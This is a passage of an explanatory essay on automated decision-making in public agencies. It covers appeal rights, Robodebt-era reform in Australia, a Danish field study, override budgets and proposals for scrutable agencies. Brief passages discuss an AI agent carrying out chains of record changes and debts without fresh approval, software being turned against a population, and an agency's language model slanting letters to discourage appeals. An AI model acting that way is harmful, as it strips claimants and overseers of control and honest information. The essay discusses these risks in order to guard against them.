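| Canada's directive | Yes | It covers software that assists officials |
| Australia's privacy rule | Slightly | The agency must describe such decisions in its privacy policy |
| *Goldberg v. Kelly* | Yes | He already receives welfare and needs it |

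If Vera had not looked at the case, Daniel would have more protection under each of the first four rows. An agency therefore has a legal reason to add an official even if she has no time to think. Galetta and Hofmann warn about such arrangements, in which the official "pushing the final button" cannot realistically check how the system reached its result. To check Daniel's score, Vera would have to search several databases by hand and then justify the time it took.

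Daniel's best protection is probably the general duty to give reasons, which many legal systems impose on public bodies whatever technology they use. A high score describes people who resemble him in the data, so it is not evidence that he had undeclared income. If he appeals, the office has to say which income he failed to declare. If it has only the score, the decision should be overturned, and Daniel will not need to prove how strongly Vera relied on the score. But he may have to go without the money until someone hears the appeal. Under *Goldberg*, the office would have to hear him before it stopped paying.

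### Errors that affect thousands at once

Daniel has to act to benefit from any of these rights. Suppose a coding error cuts 20 euros a month from the benefits of 50,000 people. Each of them loses 240 euros a year, which is hardly worth an appeal that takes months. If 2% appeal and all of them win, 1,000 people get their money back and the agency keeps 11.76 million euros a year that belongs to the other 49,000. If everybody appealed, the tribunals could not handle all the cases.

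Individual rights also take effect too late. Under the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, the right to good administration mostly protects people once an authority is dealing with their case. By then, the authority has chosen the data, the formula and the supplier, and these choices may have settled the outcome for everyone. When officials decided cases slowly by hand, someone could successfully challenge a bad practice before it had affected very many people, but software can apply the same mistake to a whole population overnight.

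Some European legal scholarship therefore proposes two collective duties. Under the first, a public body could not use a system until an independent authority had licensed it. Self-assessment would not be enough, because both the agency and its supplier have reasons to play down problems. People would gain a right not to be affected by decisions from an unlicensed system, and such decisions could be void.

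The second is automatic redress. Once an agency learned that a system might be causing harm, it would have to suspend the system, alert the licensing authority and put matters right for everyone affected without waiting for claims. Other bodies that used the same system would have to check their own decisions. This would require good records of which system had made each decision and whose data had been used in other decisions.

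Automatic redress would work well for the 20-euro error, because the agency could correct the code and recalculate every payment. It would also have suited Robodebt, which used the same unlawful method in every case. It would do much less for Tomas, the joiner whose payments to a neighbour appeared in no register. The tax office could not search its records for others like him, so it would still have to invite them to come forward.

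Both duties would also need limits. If any allegation of possible harm could suspend a system, one mistaken complaint could hold up a million pensions. The agency should have to stop making new deductions or refusals while it investigates, but go on paying. If every decision by an unlicensed system were void, people could lose benefits that the system had correctly awarded. A licensing authority would also need enough specialists to examine hundreds of systems and their updates, and a small town might reasonably object if its parking-permit software had to wait in the same queue as a fraud model. The queue would be shorter if licensing started with systems that can refuse, reduce or reclaim money.

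Australia is considering some duties of this kind. The Robodebt commission called for a consistent legal framework in 2023, and a public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). On 20 July 2026, a date given in Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), the government announced that the attorney-general would lead work on a framework for federal agencies. The Australian Government's announcement, *AI Consumer safety priorities*, promises fair, accurate and transparent decisions but gives no timetable. The industry minister, Tim Ayres, spoke of a code of practice and said there should always be a person in the chain of decision-making (The Nightly, *AI used in public service and federal agencies faces new rules*), as there already was in Daniel's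 case.

On 7 September 2026, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill to implement two of the commission's recommendations, which the government had accepted but not carried out, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt*. In *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026), Chaney argues for one standard across government instead of separate fixes, such as the recent one in aged care, which she says covers only results that are "clearly incorrect". According to a machine-written summary in OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), the bill would require risk assessments before agencies automate, let officials override high-risk systems, create a public register, give the Commonwealth Ombudsman the power to audit, and generally stop agencies from automating discretionary judgements. The summary does not mention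 licensing of systems or automatic redress.

In early November 2026, the House of Representatives was still considering the bill, and the government had not said when it would publish a draft of its own framework, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a report by the Vietnamese news outlet Tin Tức. On 5 November the Centre for Public Integrity, an independent Australian research organisation, called for compulsory audits, a public list of systems and an independent body with powers to investigate. Such a body could examine a formula before anyone had appealed against it.

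## How can a public body automate and keep control?

An outside inspector may examine an agency's formula once a year, but the agency runs it every day and changes it between inspections. Everyday control therefore depends on who in the agency may change the software, who checks the results, and who can help a person whose situation the rules do not cover.

### Publishing the rules and allowing exceptions

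For system-level bureaucracies, Bovens and Zouridis recommended hardship clauses and public access to the decision trees in the software. The Netherlands has partly tested public access since the Aerius ruling on disclosure. But an agency can publish only the rules it can find, and in the Dutch child benefit and tax systems even IT experts could not isolate the rules. An agency that wants to publish its rules should store them separately from the start, which is much easier in a new system than in a mainframe with 40 years of code.

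A hardship clause helps only if hard cases reach someone who can apply it, and the case of Tomas, the joiner, did not. Australia's aged care department planned an override for its assessors, but it never came into use, so nobody knows how well it would have worked.

### Inside four Danish policy areas

*Inside Algorithmic Bureaucracy* (Roehl and Crompvoets, 2025) examines how Danish public bodies run automated systems in practice. It covers four policy areas of differing complexity: illness benefits, a scheme to get people back to work after long illness, farm subsidies, and property valuation for tax. The smallest produces about 37,000 decisions a year and the largest 1.7 million. In all except the back-to-work scheme, software makes 70–80% of the decisions without an official. Between October 2019 and December 2020, the researchers conducted 60 interviews, collected 159 documents and made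 13 observations, sometimes following a caseworker for a whole day. They identified six points at which automation can support or undermine good administration.

Keeping control includes being able to give reasons for decisions. Standard text made the letters to farmers formally complete, but they often contained 10 to 15 pages of detailed text and maps, which few farmers could have followed. The property agencies gave better explanations. Their model uses more than 100 data points and compares each property with 15 nearby ones, and the letter lists the most important differences as pluses and minuses. A head of department said that more aggressive machine-learning methods would have given higher quality, but that the agency chose a method it could explain. As a result, some owners presumably got a less accurate valuation, but one they could dispute.

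A public body can also use software to warn people about a likely decision while they can still do something about it. The farm agency uses satellite images to check whether farmers grow the crops they receive subsidies for. A phone app marks each field green, yellow or red, and a farmer with a red field can send in evidence before the agency decides. The municipalities that ran the other two schemes sent applicants little more than a receipt. An early warning like the farmers' could have helped Marta, who turned down a job because her income support might stop without notice. But the farm scheme requires the state to monitor every farm by satellite, and Roehl and Crompvoets ask whether that is proportionate.

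Officials also need to understand both the software and the lives of the people it makes decisions about, but automation favours expertise in the software. In the back-to-work scheme, an experienced caseworker said she often warned vulnerable clients in person about the automatic letters they would get, because the letters tend to be "cold". She thought some colleagues did the same, but they never really discussed it with their manager. If she retires, the practice may disappear without anyone deciding to end it.

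Managers had trouble with oversight. The software gave them plenty of figures on incoming and completed cases, but much less information about whether the decisions were right. The farm agency displayed such figures on whiteboards at daily meetings. One head of department in illness benefits did not know how to oversee decisions that software made alone, and asked whether managers had to. The researchers found no official document dividing responsibility for oversight between units in any of the four areas.

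Quality control ranged from almost non-existent to very thorough. The municipalities and suppliers responsible for illness benefits were surprised when journalists, supervisory authorities and the national ombudsman questioned whether the automatic decisions were correct. The property agencies compare every valuation with others in the same district before they finalise it. They built this expensive check after a scandal over neighbouring homes with very different valuations. It is a good way to find outliers, but it is probably less good at finding an error that a whole district shares.

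The sixth difficulty is the complexity of connected systems, where a small change in one place can cause errors in another. The tax authorities send salary data to the municipalities with codes for each type of pay. They sometimes change the codes without clear warning, so figures in the illness-benefit software are missing or wrong. The municipality is legally responsible for any wrong decision that results, even though it changed nothing. To reduce such problems, the farm agency put lawyers, IT staff and experts in the decision process into joint teams, which write the legal guidance and configure the software at the same time. The agency's head was enthusiastic about the teams, but the researchers found that the agency still struggled.

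Nearly all these difficulties appeared in every area, although only two of the four systems used machine learning. An agency therefore cannot avoid them by using only coded rules. Roehl and Crompvoets saw the farm app, the joint teams and the property checks in use, but did not measure whether these remedies made wrong decisions rarer. They inferred their general recommendations, such as training officials in both kinds of expertise and holding managers responsible for quality, from the cases.

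The manager who could not judge quality could start by having experienced staff decide a random sample of cases again from the full file. Suppose an office makes 40,000 decisions a year and staff recheck 200 of them, which takes 100 hours at half an hour each. If they find ten errors, the best estimate is 2,000 wrong decisions a year, with a plausible range of about 1,000 to 3,600. This is imprecise, but it is enough to show that there is a problem, and the ten files may show where it comes from.

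### Responsibility as a design decision

In *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, Chris Schmitz and Joanna Bryson attribute the loss of responsibility to design choices, not to AI as such. They start from Weber's model of bureaucracy, in which officials give up much of their freedom to act on their own convictions and in return carry little blame for decisions that follow the rules. Responsibility passes up the hierarchy to politicians whom voters can remove.

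The threat of punishment influences what people do because they value their jobs, reputations and liberty. Engineers can design software to respond to incentives, but they can just as easily remove that response or wipe the memory it depends on, so punishing software achieves nothing that repairing it would not.

Schmitz and Bryson set three conditions for legitimate use. First, a person must answer for every outcome, and that person needs room to decide and something to lose. Vera, the official who had two minutes to end Daniel's housing benefit, had something to lose but hardly any room to decide, so her signature would not meet this condition. Second, staff must be able to verify that the system works correctly. Third, an agency should introduce AI only where it does not harm the faithful application of the law or "stewardship", the civil service's long-term ability to act for the public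 good.

Staff do not need to understand how a model works to verify its output. If a tool highlights the points on which two documents disagree, an official can read both documents and see whether it found the right ones. An official cannot check a prediction this way, because one file does not show whether a family's risk of homelessness is really 30%. Schmitz and Bryson are therefore too optimistic when they think such checks will remain possible as long as people can read the laws that go into an agency and the decisions that come out. They do allow for verification within a stated margin of certainty, and an agency can check the model's predictions against what happened to 1,000 families. But the official who signs the decision about one family still cannot verify the prediction for that family, and should have another reason for the decision.

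The stewardship condition protects disagreement among officials. Officials with different moral outlooks correct one another, and some question instructions or report wrongdoing. Using one system everywhere could remove that variety. It could also make a takeover easier, since Weber's occupying army had to replace the senior officials, but with enough automation it might need only their passwords. Schmitz and Bryson suggest that agencies may need to test whether a new government or an invader could quickly turn their software against the population.

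Schmitz and Bryson expect that meeting the conditions will require few sacrifices, because most public bodies are inefficient enough to improve in one respect without getting worse in another. Their expectation is plausible for a badly kept archive, but less so for an office that automates to cut staff. Schmitz and Bryson argue for their framework from theory and have not tested it in an agency.

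### When one approval covers many steps

Verification gets harder with AI agents, which carry out a series of actions towards a goal. Schmitz and Bryson note that suppliers now offer versions of their models that can instruct other digital services, or even people outside the organisation, without an official being involved. An official who used to review one output may now approve a chain of actions.

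Suppose a housing official tells an AI agent to resolve a mismatch between two addresses on a claim. The agent searches the registers, writes to the landlord, changes the address, recalculates the benefit, records a debt, sends the claimant a letter and passes the new address to the tax office. The official approved all this before anyone knew what the registers contained. If the agent takes 12 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will make at least one mistake in about 11% of its tasks. An official who read only the letter to the claimant would not see a wrong address in the tax office's files.

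The office could instead decide which steps need approval based on what each step can do. The agent could read registers and draft letters freely. Before it contacted an outsider, changed a shared record or reduced a payment, an official would have to review the evidence collected so far and give a new approval. If four of the 12 steps need approval and each approval takes three minutes, the official spends 12 minutes on the task. Approving every step would take 36 minutes, perhaps longer than doing the work by hand. The agent should also record each step and its source, so that staff can undo a mistake everywhere it spread.

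The case for these limits rests on reasoning about the task rather than on a trial in a benefits office. They have a weakness that also appeared in the experiments on reviewers. An official who receives 100 approval requests a day may soon approve them without checking, so an office would have to plant errors in some requests and measure how many its staff catch.

### A fixed number of exceptions

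*Budgeting Discretion* (Pokharel, Das and Fowler, 2026) analyses a system in which an official may depart from a rule only a limited number of times and has to choose when. This is a compromise between unlimited discretion, which may leave the rule with no force, and a ban on exceptions, which leads to wrong decisions in hard cases.

In the model, two households compete for one place in each period. The rule gives the place to the household that is worse off, but the other household might benefit more from it. The caseworker can see how much each would benefit and may override the rule at most *K* times in *T* periods. The gain from an override is how much more the other household would benefit. In the basic version this gain is zero half the time, because the household that is worse off would also benefit more.

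The best policy is to use an override only if today's gain is at least the value of keeping it for later. If *V*(*t*, *k*) is the total benefit the caseworker can expect with *t* periods and *k* overrides left, the value of keeping an override is *V*(*t* − 1, *k*) − *V*(*t* − 1, *k* − 1).

Suppose a caseworker has one override to use within two weeks. Each week, there is a 50% chance that an override would gain nothing, a 25% chance that it would gain two months of stable housing, and a 25% chance that it would gain ten. An override saved for the second week is worth three months on average (0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 10). In the first week, she should therefore use it to gain ten months but not to gain two. This policy yields 4.75 months on average, compared with 4.5 if she used the override for the first gain available.

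If the possible gains were five and seven months instead, the average would be the same and a saved override would still be worth three months. Both gains would now exceed three months, so she should take whichever comes first, and the chance that she uses the override in the first week would rise from 25% to 50%.

This example illustrates the main mathematical result. For a broad family of distributions, the rate at which an ideal caseworker uses overrides depends on the shape of the distribution of benefits, not on their size. Counting in days instead of months would change the numbers but not her decisions. She should hold back her overrides when a few cases matter far more than the rest, and use them early when the gains are similar.

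Pokharel and colleagues compared the model with records of homeless services in St. Louis from 2008 to 2014. Caseworkers placed households in emergency shelter or in transitional housing, which was scarcer and offered more support. The caseworkers had no written formula, so the researchers reconstructed their usual practice with a short decision tree that used 34 facts about each household. They counted the placements that differed from the tree's prediction, about 21% of the total, as overrides.

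Caseworkers' overrides varied with the supply of places. When four or five more households than usual had left transitional housing in the previous week, the odds that a caseworker would send a family to a shelter against the tree's prediction were about 19% lower. The odds of an override in either direction were 24% higher on Mondays than from Tuesday to Friday. Caseworkers may use up their overrides early in the week, but Pokharel and colleagues point out that weekend staffing could also explain the difference, for instance if difficult cases wait until Monday.

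These records cannot show whether a budget improves decisions, because the caseworkers never had one. Some of the apparent overrides may also be errors in the reconstructed rule. The mathematical results are proven under their assumptions, and the behaviour in St. Louis is consistent with parts of them, but an office would still have to test a real budget to find out whether it improves decisions.

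The model also assumes that the caseworker judges the gains correctly, which many reviewers in the experiments could not do. It counts total benefit, so an override moves help away from the person in greatest need. In the earlier example of two people who need a support worker, the rule would choose Dora, whose risk of homelessness was higher, and an override would choose Finn, whom the support worker would help more. The office has to decide whether it wants such overrides before it decides how often to allow them.

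A budget of exceptions also works better for allocating scarce places than for deciding legal rights. If the law entitles Tomas to a waiver because a fine would cause him serious hardship, the tax office cannot refuse him on the ground that it has already granted this month's 20 exceptions.

### Making an agency's reasoning easier to inspect

All these arrangements work only if someone can find out what the agency did and why. Caputo calls a state "scrutable" if outsiders can understand the reasons for a decision and identify who is responsible for it. He argues that American agencies have become less scrutable partly because of the procedures meant to control them. A recent revision of the national standard for fine particles in the air changed one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and produced a 200-page introduction. Adding staff and paperwork makes an agency more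 capable or more cautious, but also harder to follow. Caputo thinks AI could change this by making long records easier to understand.

He proposes three changes to the law. Agencies would keep a dossier on each AI system they use in their decisions, covering its purpose, evaluation, monitoring and versions. Before making an update so large that it amounted to amending the rule, an agency would have to go through a legal process. Marta's agency, which has its risk model retrained every three months, could then not start penalising job changes without anyone outside knowing. Finally, courts would defer less to expertise as such and more to agencies that had audited their systems against set standards, and one audit could support thousands of decisions.

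Caputo is most hopeful about using AI for routine decisions on individual claims. For technical regulations, he thinks AI could explain the record but could not remove scientific uncertainty. For choices between values, such as privacy and security, he wants AI only to set out the options, because letting it choose would make a political decision look like a technical one.

For a claimant, the most visible change would be a better letter. The office refused Ana, the cleaner, a rent subsidy after a month of extra shifts. From a better letter, she could learn that the register shows 1,520 euros, that the limit is 1,400, and that a note from her employer about the sick colleague would help her appeal. Caputo says current language models can write such explanations if they have the file, the criteria and the findings, and if the agency measures and corrects their errors.

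The main objection is that the agency would control the AI that explains its own decisions. The agency could use it to stress the benefits of a proposal, play down the costs, or word refusals to discourage appeals, all without lying. Caputo recognises this danger and wants the law to require agencies to present credible alternatives with the best arguments for them. Officials can also invent reasons after deciding, as he notes, but one official can mislead only the people whose letters she writes, while a single instruction to a language model could slant every letter the agency sends.

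Caputo believes that existing technology could support the basic version of his proposal, but he has not tested whether it would help claimants, judges or legislators understand decisions better. A trial should test this and also measure what the explanations leave out. Ana's letter could be correct in every figure but omit the clause that lets the office disregard income unlikely to recur, and she would then see no reason to appeal. An adviser from outside the agency who had the file, the statute and perhaps a different model would be more likely to notice the omission.
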